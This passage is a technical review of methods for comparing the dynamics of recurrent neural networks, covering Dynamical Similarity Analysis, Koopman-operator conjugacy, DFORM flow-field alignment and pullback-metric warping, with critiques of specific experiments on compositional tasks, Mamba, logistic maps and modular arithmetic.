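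Bertram and colleagues count DSA among the measures that are insensitive to how units are organised. But similar scores may be correct here for a measure of dynamics, because both groups of neurons belong to the same system and delay embedding is meant to recover a system's dynamics from a partial record. Testing whether DSA misses a functional reorganisation would require comparing two separately trained recurrent networks, as the digit experiment did for classifiers.

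## Networks that learn to combine simpler computations

The hand-built ring attractor let researchers test DSA on changes whose effects they knew. In *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar test with trained networks, using tasks made up of simpler tasks. A network that has learned some of the component tasks should share part of its dynamics with a network that has learned the combined task. They used this expectation to compare DSA with CKA and Procrustes distance.

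### Components that networks reuse

The expectation comes from *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024), in which Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo trained single networks on up to 15 related tasks. In one task, MemoryPro, the network had to hold an angle through a delay and then report it. Another task was the same except that the network had to respond in the opposite direction. A separate rule input indicated the current task.

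To find out whether two tasks used the same fixed points, Driscoll and colleagues blended their rule inputs:

u = (1 − α) u₁ + α u₂

Driscoll's team searched for fixed points at about 20 values of α between 0 and 1. If a fixed point moved smoothly from its position in one task to its position in the other and kept its stability, they counted it as shared. A jump suggested that the tasks used different fixed points, although another path between the two inputs might have connected them. The two memory tasks shared a ring attractor that stored the direction. The team call such reusable pieces of dynamics motifs.

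Motifs also affected how well networks learned a new task. The researchers trained networks on two tasks, then froze everything except the weights of a new rule input and trained them to remember a direction and respond in the opposite one. Networks whose earlier tasks included both remembering and reversing learned the new task about as quickly as networks trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks that had not been trained to reverse a direction learned it slowly or failed.

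### Adding attractors together

Guilhot and colleagues began with simulated systems, using the Lorenz equations:

dx/dt = σ(y − x), dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − βz

With σ set to 10 and β to 2.667, the value of ρ determines whether the state settles at a single fixed point, settles at one of two, or circles irregularly around two unstable ones. All three measures scored systems of the same type as more similar than systems of different types. The gap was 0.26 for DSA, 0.13 for Procrustes distance and 0.11 for CKA.

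The next test added two different samples of noise to the same 200-step trajectory and compared the results. The researchers halved the noise twice, from a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.0025, with the trajectories scaled to fit in a sphere of radius 1. A measure that ignored the noise would give the same score at all three levels. Across 1,400 comparisons, the dissimilarity changed by 0.017 for DSA, 0.039 for Procrustes distance and 0.045 for CKA. DSA changed the least, but its scores were the furthest from zero, even though both noisy trajectories contained the same attractor.

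In the last test, one of the two recordings also contained a second attractor, which the researchers shrank in steps along with the noise. They expected the dissimilarity to fall linearly and fitted a line to it. R² was 0.99 for DSA, 0.97 for Procrustes distance and 0.96 for CKA.

These differences are tiny, and Guilhot's team describes DSA's advantage here as very slight. A straight line may also be the wrong standard. If the team halved the second attractor at each step, as they did the noise, its amplitudes were in the ratio 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. A measure exactly proportional to those amplitudes would have an R² of 0.964, about what CKA scored. Adding two trajectories also differs from what the trained networks do, since they use a motif in whichever part of a task needs it.

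### How the DSA settings were chosen

DSA was also tuned, which the other measures did not need. Guilhot and colleagues searched for the number of delays and the interval between them that gave the best results on these same attractor tests, and chose 33 delays at an interval of 6, so DSA's lead on the attractors is partly a result of tuning. The trained networks provide a fairer comparison because the researchers kept the same settings for them.

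The chosen settings are extreme, since 6 steps was the longest whole-number interval the search allowed for 33 delays in a 200-step recording. Each embedded observation covers almost the entire recording, so each trial yields only eight observations, or two if the 33 delays do not include the present moment. DSA then has at most seven steps per trial to fit its rule, so the fit must rely heavily on differences between trials. Guilhot's team report that other settings changed the numbers but not the overall pattern.

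A researcher can make part of this choice without looking at the distances. The faster versions of DSA by Behrad and colleagues set the number of retained directions by discarding those too weak to distinguish from noise, though this rule does not set the delays. When they observed a Lorenz system through 128 channels with moderate noise, the rule recovered the correct number of directions, three.

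### Networks trained on the components

The second test used four decision tasks in which a network received two noisy streams of numbers and had to choose one based on their averages. Task A required it to choose the stream with the higher average, task B the one with the lower average, and task C the one with the higher average after a delay. The combined task required it to choose the stream with the lower average after a delay.

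| Group | Earlier training | Weights trained on the combined task |
|---|---|---|
| Master | None | All |
| Full pretraining, unfrozen | A, B and C | All |
| Full pretraining, frozen | A, B and C | Input weights only |
| Partial pretraining | Some of A, B and C | Input weights only |
| Master, frozen | None | Input weights only |
| Untrained | None | None |

Guilhot and colleagues trained 72 networks for each condition, half plain and half gated, with various activation functions, sizes and training settings. They compared each network with the Master network with the same configuration. They predicted that fully pretrained networks would be closest to Master, partially pretrained ones further away and untrained ones furthest. They made no prediction about the frozen Master group or about which of the two fully pretrained groups would be closer.

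Only DSA produced the expected order, and it did so again when fully pretrained networks served as the reference. Their median DSA dissimilarity was 0.271 to Master, 0.341 to partially pretrained networks and 0.600 to untrained ones. The next table gives p-values from tests of whether each group's dissimilarity to Master differed from that of the fully pretrained group.

| Group | DSA | CKA | Procrustes distance |
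|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Master, frozen | 0.0003 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Partial pretraining | 0.016 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Full pretraining, unfrozen | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

CKA and Procrustes distance did not distinguish even untrained networks from fully pretrained ones. Similarly, in an earlier SVCCA comparison, trained ReLU networks looked more like untrained ReLU networks than like trained tanh networks. The cause of the CKA and Procrustes result is unknown, though Guilhot's team speculate that noise affects DSA less.

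The difference between partial and full pretraining is the part of the result most relevant to composition, but it has the weakest statistical support. It was barely significant in the gated networks (p = 0.046) and not significant in the plain ones (p = 0.22).

CKA and Procrustes distance did not respond to what networks had learned in the comparison with Master, but they did in another analysis. Guilhot and colleagues compared every training group with every other and calculated the share of tasks each pair had in common. For example, a network trained on A and the combined task has a 50% overlap with one trained only on the combined task. Dissimilarity fell as overlap rose under all three measures, and overlap accounted for 52% of the variance in DSA scores, 40% for Procrustes distance and 30% for CKA. None of the measures changed gradually among networks with partial overlap.

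### Is the expected order right?

The researchers set the expected order themselves, based on fixed points that Driscoll and colleagues had found in other networks. They did not check for shared fixed points in their own networks. If the expected order is wrong for these networks, DSA scores better on the test by reproducing the wrong order.

We have some doubt about the partially pretrained group, because a network that has mastered the combined task may have built the missing motif itself. In the earlier study, some networks that lacked the motif for reversing a direction eventually developed a new one, even though only the weights of the rule input could change. We can't know in advance how closely a new motif would resemble Master's.

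The order is also a coarse prediction, since a measure that ranked the three groups at random would be right one time in six. The groups differ in how much training they received as well as in which components they learned, so a measure that detected only the amount of training could produce the same order. A better control would be to pretrain networks on equal numbers of tasks, some with the relevant components and some without, as Driscoll and colleagues did when they studied learning speed.

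Another difficulty is that Guilhot and colleagues analysed only the 200 steps in which the network received the two streams. Their comparison therefore left out the delay that followed, when the network would most need what it had learned from task C.

### What "behaviourally relevant" means

Activity can differ between two networks without affecting their outputs. Guilhot and colleagues therefore asked whether each measure's scores were behaviourally relevant, meaning that networks scored as more dissimilar also differ more in accuracy.

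Comparing networks with Master in six successive stages of training gave 3,456 pairs. DSA dissimilarity rose with the accuracy gap, with a slope of 0.22. The slopes for CKA and Procrustes distance were −0.08 and −0.05, so networks with more similar accuracy looked slightly less similar by these measures. Even for DSA, the accuracy gap explained only 12–13% of the variance, and the fitted dissimilarity for two networks with equal accuracy was 0.40.

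This is a weak test of whether networks compute in the same way, because equally accurate networks can use different strategies. Guilhot's team argue that their tasks are too simple to allow several correct strategies, but they did not verify this. A network early in training is also likely to be both inaccurate and unlike Master, so the amount of training alone could produce the correlation. The pairs are also not independent, because each Master network appears in many of them, so the p-value of 3.3 × 10⁻⁴⁷ overstates the strength of the evidence.

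Disabling part of a network gives more direct evidence. Driscoll and colleagues silenced groups of units that were active during particular computations. Silencing a group linked to delayed responses disrupted the fixed points used for responding and impaired only tasks with a delayed response. A similar experiment could show whether the dynamics that DSA scores as shared produce the behaviour.

### Mamba and the reservoir explanation

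Guilhot and colleagues then repeated the comparison with Mamba, a state space model. State space models are recurrent networks in which the next state is a linear function of the previous one. In Mamba, the current input also determines how much of the old state to keep. The Mamba networks learned the combined task 2.7 times as fast as the other networks, and 99% of them succeeded, compared with 91% of the others.

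The groups' DSA distances from Master did not follow the expected order. The untrained and fully pretrained groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.75), and partially pretrained networks were closer to Master than fully pretrained ones. The frozen Master group, which could learn only through its input weights, was clearly the furthest away.

Guilhot's team hypothesize that Mamba learned these tasks much as a reservoir network does, but they say this needs more detailed analysis. A reservoir is a recurrent network that stays fixed during training. Its varied responses to input already contain what the task needs, so training only has to adjust the layers that read them out.

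The geometric scores are evidence against a strict version of the reservoir explanation, in which training leaves the hidden states unchanged. If that were true, trained and untrained networks would be equally far from Master under any measure. But CKA and Procrustes distance separated the untrained Mamba networks from the fully pretrained ones, with p-values of about 10⁻²⁶. Training must have changed the states, even if it left the dynamics that DSA fits largely unchanged. Here the geometric measures detected an effect of training that DSA did not, the reverse of the result for the other networks.

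The frozen Master group also shows why a DSA distance is hard to interpret here. This group and the untrained group both had untrained recurrent weights, yet DSA placed one far from Master and the other close to it. The difference must come from the trained input weights. InputDSA might help, but it assumes that input adds to the recurrent contribution, whereas in Mamba the input also changes the recurrence.

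Research on S4, an older state space model, makes the reservoir explanation more plausible. In *Memory Determines Learning Direction*, Guan, Kubota and colleagues (2025) fixed the recurrent weights of S4 models at their starting values and trained the rest. The models learned faster and performed as well or better on a set of tasks with long inputs. However, the fixed weights were designed to give a long memory, and this result does not show that Mamba's dynamics stay the same when they can change during training.

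### Remainders after division by three

Even a simple arithmetic problem can have more than one good strategy. In *Phase Codes Emerge in Recurrent Neural Networks Optimized for Modular Arithmetic* (2025), networks of 100 units received three numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, as brief pulses. They had to output 1 if the sum was divisible by three and −1 otherwise. The researchers trained 90 networks, varying the activation function, the units' time constant, the noise and the random seed. Only the last three of the 50 time steps counted towards the task error, so the networks' earlier activity could vary a lot.

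Some networks learned a phase code. Their state circled on a closed loop, and each pulse pushed it forwards or backwards along the loop. In an ideal version, an input of n shifts the phase by 2πn/3. The inputs 2, 2 and 1 then shift it by 10π/3, which is one full turn plus 4π/3, the same as a single 2. Multiples of three add only full turns, so they don't change the position. The state never stops moving, but every trial has the same length, so the final position still identifies the remainder.

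To check this mechanism, the researchers delivered pulses at every point of the cycle in one such network. Each number produced nearly the same shift regardless of when it arrived, and the summed shifts predicted the three clusters in which trials ended.

Other networks found different solutions:

- In the hexagon solution, pulses moved the state clockwise among fixed points arranged in a hexagon.
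- In the lattice solution, the fixed points formed a grid, and each number moved the state by a particular step across it.
- In the line solution, pulses moved the state along a row of attractors.
- The star solution used fast oscillations, but trials ended in nine clusters instead of three.

The line solution is possible partly because the task is short. Three numbers can add up to at most 6, so a network can keep a running total and learn which totals are divisible by three, without wrapping around. With many more numbers, the total would exceed the range the line can represent, while an ideal phase code could continue indefinitely. Every trial in the study had three numbers, so the results could not show this difference.

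*Phase Codes Emerge in Recurrent Neural Networks Optimized for Modular Arithmetic* maps the DSA distances between all its networks in two dimensions. The phase-code network lay in a distinct region, surrounded by a variety of other solutions. But the researchers identified the solutions by inspecting individual networks, and the paper does not report how many networks were of each type or test whether DSA distances are larger between types than within them. Some of the spread may also reflect differences in speed, because DSA is sensitive to speed and the units' time constants ranged from 20 to 200 milliseconds.

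The study shows that one simple task can produce varied dynamics. It did not compute CKA, RSA or Procrustes distance, so it does not establish that dynamics and geometry disagree. The solutions differ visibly in shape, so a geometric score might well distinguish them too.

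## Logistic maps on which a dynamical measure gives the wrong answer

Godara and colleagues tested DSA on pairs of very small systems built to be topologically conjugate, so the right answers were known. DSA often scored these pairs as different. They also describe two non-conjugate systems whose dynamics look identical in the form that DSA compares. In their view, a small DSA distance does not establish conjugacy and a large one does not rule it out.

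### A linear rule for measurements

The objection concerns the Koopman operator, which DSA's fitted matrices approximate. Suppose a system moves its state from x to f(x), and let u be any measurement of the state, such as x itself, x² or cos x. The Koopman operator K turns u into the same measurement taken one step later:

(Ku)(x) = u(f(x))

If f maps 0.2 to 0.32, then Ku at 0.2 equals u at 0.32. K is linear even when f is not, because applying K to the sum of two measurements gives the same result as applying K to each and adding the results.

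For the logistic map f(x) = kx(1 − x), no finite list of powers of x describes K exactly, because K doubles the degree of each power. It takes x to kx − kx² and x² to a polynomial of degree four. The overview *Koopman operator theory* (2026) explains that a finite matrix is exact only for a set of measurements that K maps into itself.

Let Φ(x) be a list of measurements of the system f, and Ψ(y) a list of measurements of another system g. Their Koopman matrices F and G satisfy

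Φ(f(x)) = FΦ(x) and Ψ(g(y)) = GΨ(y)

Now suppose that a relabelling h makes the two systems conjugate, so that h(f(x)) = g(h(x)). Measuring the relabelled state h(x) is also a way of measuring x. If the list Φ is rich enough, each measurement in Ψ(h(x)) is therefore a weighted sum of those in Φ(x), and a matrix P holds the weights:

Ψ(h(x)) = PΦ(x)

Taking a step and then relabelling gives

PFΦ(x) = PΦ(f(x)) = Ψ(h(f(x)))

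while relabelling and then taking a step gives

GPΦ(x) = GΨ(h(x)) = Ψ(g(h(x)))

The two results are equal for every x, so PF = GP. If P is invertible, then G = PFP⁻¹, which has the same form as C A₂ C⁻¹ in DSA.

### Which matrices a relabelling can produce

DSA looks for a rotation or reflection that turns one matrix into the other. Godara and colleagues argue that this search leaves out some matrices that relabelling can produce and includes some that it can't.

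For the measurements 1, x and x², the relabelling h(x) = 2x leaves the constant unchanged, doubles x and quadruples x², so P = diag(1, 2, 4). This matrix stretches some directions more than others, so it is not a rotation. No relabelling gives diag(1, 2, 5), because doubling x must multiply x² by four. In general, a relabelling must preserve products of measurements, and most rotations do not. For numbers between −1 and 1, Godara and colleagues describe a matrix that swaps the constant measurement with x, after scaling both to the same size. The matrix is a reflection, but no relabelling produces it, because relabelling states cannot make a constant measurement vary.

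Suppose the measurements in each list are orthonormal, meaning that the square of each measurement averages 1 and the product of any two different measurements averages 0. These averages depend on how much weight each state receives. P is then a rotation or reflection exactly when h carries the weights of one system over to those of the other. If all states between −1 and 1 have equal weight in both systems, the mirror image h(x) = −x meets this condition, but a relabelling that stretches one part of the interval and squeezes another does not.

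Glaz (2024) had already pointed out in *Efficient pseudometrics for data-driven comparisons of nonlinear dynamical systems* that DSA cannot guarantee a distance of zero between conjugate systems, because it allows only rotations and reflections.

### The logistic-map test

The logistic map moves a number between 0 and 1 to kx(1 − x). With k = 2 the state settles at 0.5. With k = 3.2 it ends up alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80, and with k = 4 it is chaotic. Godara and colleagues took ten equally spaced values of k from 2 to 4 and gave each map a twin by relabelling its states with

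h(x) = x + θ sin(πx)

With θ = 0.1, this relabelling moves the point 0.5 to 0.6, so the twin of the k = 2 map settles at 0.6. The relabelling also stretches distances near 0 and shrinks distances near 1, both by 31%.

They measured the originals and the twins with the same list of sines and cosines. *Data-Driven Operator Theoretic Methods for Phase Space Learning and Analysis* (2021) shows that the two Koopman matrices would be identical if the measurements were relabelled along with the states. But a researcher comparing two unfamiliar systems does not know the relabelling, so they cannot make this adjustment.

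Godara and colleagues computed one table of distances among the ten original maps and another of distances between the originals and their twins. They then checked whether the two tables had the same pattern, as they should if relabelling has no effect. For DSA, the correlation between the tables fell below 0.5 before θ reached 0.30, so even the relative distances became unreliable.

Their alternative, conjugacy-based similarity analysis (CSA), starts from a family of candidate relabellings h_θ. For each candidate it finds the matrix P_θ by regression, and its score is the smallest value of

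‖P_θF − GP_θ‖ / ‖P_θ‖

The correlation between the tables stayed close to 1 under CSA, and the value of θ that it selected closely followed the true one.

CSA had a large advantage because the family it searched contained the true relabelling, and θ was the only unknown. For two trained networks, nobody knows which family to search. Godara and colleagues acknowledge this advantage. They wanted to isolate a mathematical problem and do not present CSA as a finished tool.

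The logistic maps also show that CSA's result depends on the family of relabellings it uses. Four of the ten values of k lie strictly between 2 and 3, and the four corresponding maps are all topologically conjugate. Each has one attracting fixed point, which nearby states approach from alternating sides. A complete test of conjugacy would give zero for all six pairs. But the slope of the map at that fixed point is 2 − k, and no relabelling in the family can change this slope, so CSA cannot match the maps. The experiment therefore tests whether a score ignores one kind of smooth relabelling, which is narrower than testing whether it detects conjugacy.

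A much larger family of relabellings would create the opposite problem. When n is large, h(x) = xⁿ squeezes almost all the states towards 0, which is a fixed point of every logistic map. The relabelled measurements are then nearly constant, and constants stay constant in both systems, so PF and GP almost agree whatever the values of k. If the family included these relabellings, CSA could give a distance near zero even between the maps with k = 2 and k = 4. A practical version would need to limit how strongly a relabelling can squeeze the states.

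### The same map measured in two ways

In another test, Godara and colleagues compared the logistic maps without relabelling any states. They measured one side of each comparison with sines and cosines and the other with Legendre polynomials. The table shows how well the resulting distances reproduced the pattern obtained when both sides used the same measurements.

| Method | Correlation | Normalised error |
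|---|---|---|
| DSA | 0.671 | 0.741 |
| CSA | 0.977 | 0.212 |

They then moved gradually from one set of measurements to the other. DSA's error rose almost in proportion to the distance between the sets, while CSA did well until the sets were far apart.

Delay embedding can produce a mismatch similar to measuring one network with waves and the other with polynomials, which nobody using DSA would do deliberately. The mismatch can arise because DSA keeps the strongest directions in each network's own recording, and these can differ between two conjugate systems.

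### What equal variance can fix

The size of the problem depends on a step in DSA that rescales the recorded directions. This step brought the distance to zero in the earlier example of a circle and an ellipse. The norms of two similar matrices show why DSA needs it. Consider a rotation by 30 degrees per step and the same rotation with its first axis stretched tenfold:

R = [0.87, −0.5; 0.5, 0.87]

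SRS⁻¹ = [0.87, −5; 0.05, 0.87]

The two matrices have Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of about 1.41 and 5.15. Changing C does not change either norm, so no rotation or reflection can bring the matrices closer than 3.73. The smallest distance they can reach is 4.52.

DSA's full procedure gives a distance of zero for this pair. It factorises the recorded data as X = UΣVᵀ and fits its linear rule to the rows of Vᵀ, which are uncorrelated time series of equal variance. Stretching the state space replaces X with MX, where M is invertible, so the rows of X and MX have the same span. The rows of each version of Vᵀ form an orthonormal basis of that span, so the two versions can differ only by a rotation or reflection, which DSA's search can find. The same holds with delay embedding, as long as DSA keeps every direction that contains data. If it keeps only the strongest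 directions, stretching can change which ones it keeps.

The order of the steps matters too. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026), which uses DSA to compare models of cognition, warns against giving all components equal variance before reducing their number. The remaining directions would no longer follow the network's main movements, so DSA would measure something else. The study therefore reduced the states to their principal components without rescaling them at that stage.

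In the earlier example, DSA scored a rule that pulls every number toward one half as different from a rippled version of the same rule. Godara and colleagues applied delay embedding to this pair, simulating 50 trajectories of 150 steps for each system and using 100 delays. The CSA score never rose above about 0.08. Keeping more directions did not help DSA. For one ripple, the DSA distance, unadjusted for matrix size, hardly changed between 5 and 99 directions.

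They describe this as the setting DSA was designed for, but their fit left out the rescaling to equal variance. Some of the distance may therefore come from unequal variances, as in the stretched rotation, and the experiment does not show how much. CSA also used extra information here, because its measurements at states outside the recordings were computed from the known update rules.

Rescaling would not solve the whole problem. In the linear system, the distance from one half is multiplied by r at each step, and a recording of the state contains only that rate of decay. The twin's ripple bends the recording, so near the fixed point the recording is a sum of terms that are multiplied by r, r³, r⁵ and so on at each step (0.8, 0.51 and 0.33 for r = 0.8). The fitted matrices then have different eigenvalues, so no invertible matrix, and therefore no rotation, can turn one into the other. A check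 by Godara and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. Two directions were enough to predict the linear system, but the prediction error for its twin with r = 0.8 kept falling until the fit had about eight directions.

So the restriction to rotations may be less of a problem than the choice of measurements. Suppose one recording contains exactly the relabelled states of the other, and every recorded state counts equally. The relabelling then carries one recording's weights over to the other's, and DSA's equal-variance coordinates are orthonormal under these weights. With a rich enough set of measurements, the true P would therefore be a rotation or reflection, by the same condition that Godara and colleagues use in their objection. They applied that condition with all parts of the interval weighted equally, whether or not the system visited them. In practice, though, two networks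 seldom visit matching states equally often, and recordings give only a limited set of measurements.

### Different systems with matching operators

For the opposite error, Godara and colleagues use a result from ergodic theory, which studies the long-run statistics of dynamical systems. In a simplified version of their example, the state of the first system is a sequence of coin tosses that extends endlessly in both directions, and the whole sequence shifts one place at each step. The second system does the same with rolls of a three-sided die.

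The Koopman operators of these systems are the same up to the infinite-dimensional equivalent of a rotation or reflection. One can build measurements from the results at a few places, such as the product of a number that depends on the result at place 0 and one that depends on the result at place 3. After one step, the same measurement uses places 1 and 4. Every such measurement belongs to an endless chain of shifted copies, and both systems have infinitely many chains. Pairing the chains of one system with those of the other gives the transformation that turns one operator into the other.

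But the systems are not conjugate, since conjugate systems have the same number of fixed points. A sequence is a fixed point only if it repeats a single symbol forever, so the coin has two fixed points and the die has three.

DSA would make this error on recordings of the current toss or roll. Earlier results do not help linear regression predict the next one, so the fitted rule can only shift the earlier results down the list of delays. It does this the same way for both systems, so the distance between them approaches zero as the recordings get longer.

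This example is very different from most of the networks in the earlier cases. *Algorithmic (Semi-)Conjugacy via Koopman Operator Theory* (Redman, Fonoberova et al., 2022) compares dynamical systems by their Koopman eigenvalues, and cites a result that systems with matching eigenvalues are conjugate if their operators have purely discrete spectra. The coin and the die do not meet this condition because, apart from the constant, their measurements belong to the continuous part of the spectrum, which typically appears in chaotic systems. A flip-flop network that settles at stable fixed points is closer to the discrete case, but even there a fit to recordings gives only some of the eigenvalues, and only for the regions that the network visited.

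### The case for DSA

In their 2023 preprint, Ostrow and colleagues wrote that DSA "may be capturing similarity at the level of topology" and hoped to prove the connection rigorously in later work. In the published version, they wrote more firmly that "DSA quantifies how far two dynamical systems are from being conjugate." The counterexamples show that this is not true in general, but they are consistent with the preprint's suggestion that DSA often responds to topology, as it did when researchers bent and cut the ring attractor.

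The restriction to rotations also has a purpose. It makes DSA a proper metric, so the distance from one network to another is never greater than the distance by way of a third. Ostrow and colleagues wanted this property because clustering and classification methods often depend on it. Allowing any invertible matrix, their option for users who care only about conjugacy, creates false positives of its own. Consider

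I = [1, 0; 0, 1] and J = [1, 1; 0, 1]

Under I, every state is a fixed point. Under J, the first unit adds the second unit's value at every step, so most states drift forever. Squeezing the first axis by a factor of 1,000 reduces the entry that causes the drift from 1 to 0.001, and stronger squeezing makes it arbitrarily small. The distance between the two systems therefore has a lower limit of zero, although they are not conjugate. Comparing eigenvalues also fails to distinguish them, since both eigenvalues of each matrix are 1.

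Eigenvalues can still reveal equivalences that linear methods miss. Redman and colleagues compared two iterative algorithms whose variables are related by an exponential function, and found nearly the same eigenvalues, though the smallest ones differed most. For another pair, the result depended on the algorithms' starting points, which led to different kinds of long-run behaviour.

Glaz proposes comparing eigenvalues and trajectories together. The method converts each system to coordinates in which its Koopman matrix is diagonal, then looks for an alignment that matches both the eigenvalues and the trajectories. The 30-degree rotation and its stretched version have the same diagonal matrix, so the difference that affected the direct comparison disappears. When systems are not conjugate, the alignment that best matches the eigenvalues may not best match the trajectories, and Glaz's scores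 account for this trade-off. The method assumes that each matrix can be diagonalized, an assumption that fails for J.

Godara and colleagues accept that two systems can share something meaningful, such as the same predictive structure under a fixed set of delays, without being conjugate. A DSA distance can reasonably support a claim about this kind of similarity. A researcher making a claim about attractors also needs evidence about the attractors themselves, for example from a search for fixed points.

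### Aligning the flow fields directly

Chen and colleagues avoid Koopman matrices altogether. Their method of lining up the arrows of two flow fields, called DFORM, trains a neural network to act as the relabelling φ. For systems dx/dt = f(x) and dy/dt = g(y), it looks for a φ with

Dφ(x) f(x) = c(x) g(φ(x))

Dφ, the matrix of derivatives of φ, converts an arrow in the first state space into an arrow in the second. The positive number c(x) allows the arrows to differ in length. If the equation holds everywhere, φ maps every trajectory of one system onto a trajectory of the other, and the systems have the same number and types of fixed points and cycles. The training compares arrows in both state spaces because a φ that matches them well in one can match them poorly in the other.

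| Method | What it needs | Relabellings it considers | Differences in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | Recorded trajectories | Rotations and reflections of the fitted coordinates | Detects them |
| CSA | Koopman matrices, their measurements and a family of candidates | Members of the family | Detects them if the family is smooth in both directions |
| DFORM | The flow fields of both systems | Smooth maps that a neural network can learn | Ignores them by default |

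DFORM does not need to simulate trajectories, and it can examine states that a network would rarely reach on its own, including those near saddles. This suits trained networks, whose equations the researcher knows. With brain recordings, the researcher must first fit a model, and any errors in the model carry over to the comparison. As Chen and colleagues describe it, DFORM applies only to systems that change continuously in time, so it could not compare logistic maps, which change in discrete steps.

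Because DFORM ignores speed, it can treat a network that oscillates once per second as equivalent to one that oscillates twice per second. That is correct when testing whether both have a closed loop, but a network trained to produce a particular frequency would fail its task at the wrong speed. Chen and colleagues note that users can make the method sensitive to speed.

A low DFORM score does not rule out topological equivalence. Suppose two systems each have a single attracting fixed point. In one, both coordinates decay at the same rate, so states approach the point along straight lines. In the other, one coordinate decays twice as fast, so most paths are curved. A continuous relabelling can turn one system into the other, but no smooth relabelling with a smooth inverse matches their directions of motion everywhere. The score may also be low because the neural network fails to find a good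 relabelling that exists.

High scores can also be misleading, because DFORM averages the cosine between arrows over a sample of states. If the arrows point in opposite directions in a region containing 1% of the sampled states and match perfectly everywhere else, the average is still 0.98. If that region surrounds a fixed point, the point attracts nearby states in one system and repels them in the other.

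## Recurrent networks compared by how they stretch their inputs and states

A relabelling can change all the distances between states and still leave two systems conjugate. For some tasks, though, those distances are a large part of what the network computes. A network that has to ignore one of its inputs can use its dynamics to bring together the states that differ only in that input. Arthur Pellegrino and Angus Chadwick propose in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* that recurrent networks compute this way, by warping their representation of the task variables over time.

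### How far apart a network places nearby inputs

Suppose a network has two units, each with its own constant input. The first unit keeps all of its activity from one step to the next, and the second keeps half:

x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + u₁

x₂(t+1) = 0.5 x₂(t) + u₂

Both units start at zero. After one step the state is (u₁, u₂), and after ten steps it is about (10u₁, 2u₂). Changing u₁ by 0.1 therefore moves the state by 0.1 after one step and by about 1 after ten. The same change in u₂ moves it by 0.1 after one step and by about 0.2 after ten.

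Let S be the matrix of these sensitivities, with one column for each task variable. After ten steps S = diag(10, 2). The pullback metric is

G = SᵀS

which here is diag(100, 4). Papers usually write it JᵀJ, because S is the Jacobian of the map from task variables to states, but J here still means the Jacobian of the network's update rule. If the task variables change by a small amount δ, the squared distance between the old and new states is δᵀGδ. The diagonal entries of G give the squared stretch for each variable. The off-diagonal entries, which are zero in this example, show whether two variables move the state in similar directions. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) describes them as local correlations between the ways a network encodes its variables.

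The sensitivities follow a rule of their own. With input weights B and inputs that equal the task variables,

S(t+1) = J(t) S(t) + B

At each step, recurrence stretches or shrinks the differences that earlier input produced, and the current input adds new ones. The dynamics therefore directly produce the geometry. Pellegrino and Chadwick derive the continuous-time version and add a column to S for time, which contains the velocity of the state. At a fixed point this column is zero, but the columns for the task variables can be nonzero.

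The starting state can also be one of the variables. The metric then distinguishes the two earlier networks, which passed through identical states because their second unit was silent. One network shrinks differences in that unit's starting activity, and the other stretches them.

The metric still does not determine the dynamics. For example, a network that keeps every state fixed and one that rotates all states around the origin both preserve the distances between states. Their metrics have the same entries for the starting state and differ only in the time column.

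### Compressing what the task makes irrelevant

The theorem by Pellegrino and Chadwick that inputs constrain the set of states gives a reason to look at geometry. If m variables describe the possible inputs, this set has at most m + 1 dimensions, the extra one being time. A network that receives two angles will usually have states on a torus whether or not anyone has trained it, so what training changes is mostly the spacing. (The topology of the attractors is a separate matter, and training can certainly change that.)

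In the first trained example, a 100-unit network performs the familiar task in which a context cue selects one of two noisy inputs. The network must report the sign of the selected input at the end of the trial. Early in a trial, equal changes in the two inputs moved the network's state by roughly equal amounts. By the end, the irrelevant input hardly moved the state, and the network had stretched the relevant input around zero, where the correct answer changes from −1 to 1.

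This description agrees with older accounts based on selection vectors, which linearise the dynamics near fixed points. The new analysis does not require finding fixed points. During the trial, the direction in which the relevant input moves the state became better aligned with the leading direction of the recurrent weights, while the irrelevant input's direction became less aligned.

In the second task, a network received two angles in sequence and had to reproduce them in order after a delay. It could rotate the torus without changing its shape, so that each angle aligned with the readout in turn, or compress the torus along whichever angle it was not reporting. The trained network did some of each. The shape stayed stable during the delay. At recall, the network compressed the angle it was not reporting, and the readout aligned with the angle it was reporting. A network trained on three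 angles compressed the two it was not reporting.

Warping that accompanies a computation could be a by-product of it, so Pellegrino and Chadwick manipulated the warping directly in the context task, as described in their supplement. In some networks, they added a penalty that kept the two inputs equally stretched. In others, they first trained only the recurrent weights, without using task error, until the squared stretch of the relevant input approached 50 times that of the irrelevant one. They then froze those weights and trained everything else on the task.

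| Network | Mean squared error on test trials |
|---|---|
| Trained normally | 0.001 ± 0.002 |
| Trained with equal stretching enforced | 0.239 ± 0.257 |
| Recurrent weights left untrained | 0.234 ± 0.259 |
| Recurrent weights trained only to warp | 0.001 ± 0.001 |
| Untrained | 0.968 ± 0.708 |

Pellegrino and Chadwick conclude that warping is both necessary and sufficient for this task, but the evidence that it is necessary is weaker than their conclusion suggests. A network that always output zero would have an error of 1, so the networks without unequal stretching still did much of the task, and their results varied widely. In principle, a network could also leave the irrelevant input uncompressed and rotate it into a direction that doesn't affect the readout. The penalty may only have made a good solution harder to find.

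The sufficiency result is more striking, but the researchers overstate it by writing that the warping stage used no task information. That stage's target specified which input to compress in each context, which is the hard part of the task. The experiment does show that once recurrence has compressed the right input, the remaining weights can learn the rest of the task.

### Metric similarity analysis

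Cayco Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds*, turn the pullback metric into a score for comparing networks, metric similarity analysis (MSA). Both networks receive the same range of inputs. At each input, the method takes their metrics G₁ and G₂ and solves

G₁v = λG₂v

Each λ says how many times larger the squared stretch is in the first network than in the second, along one direction v in the space of task variables. The similarity at that input is

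√(λ_min / λ_max)

and the MSA score is its average over all inputs. It runs from 0 to 1.

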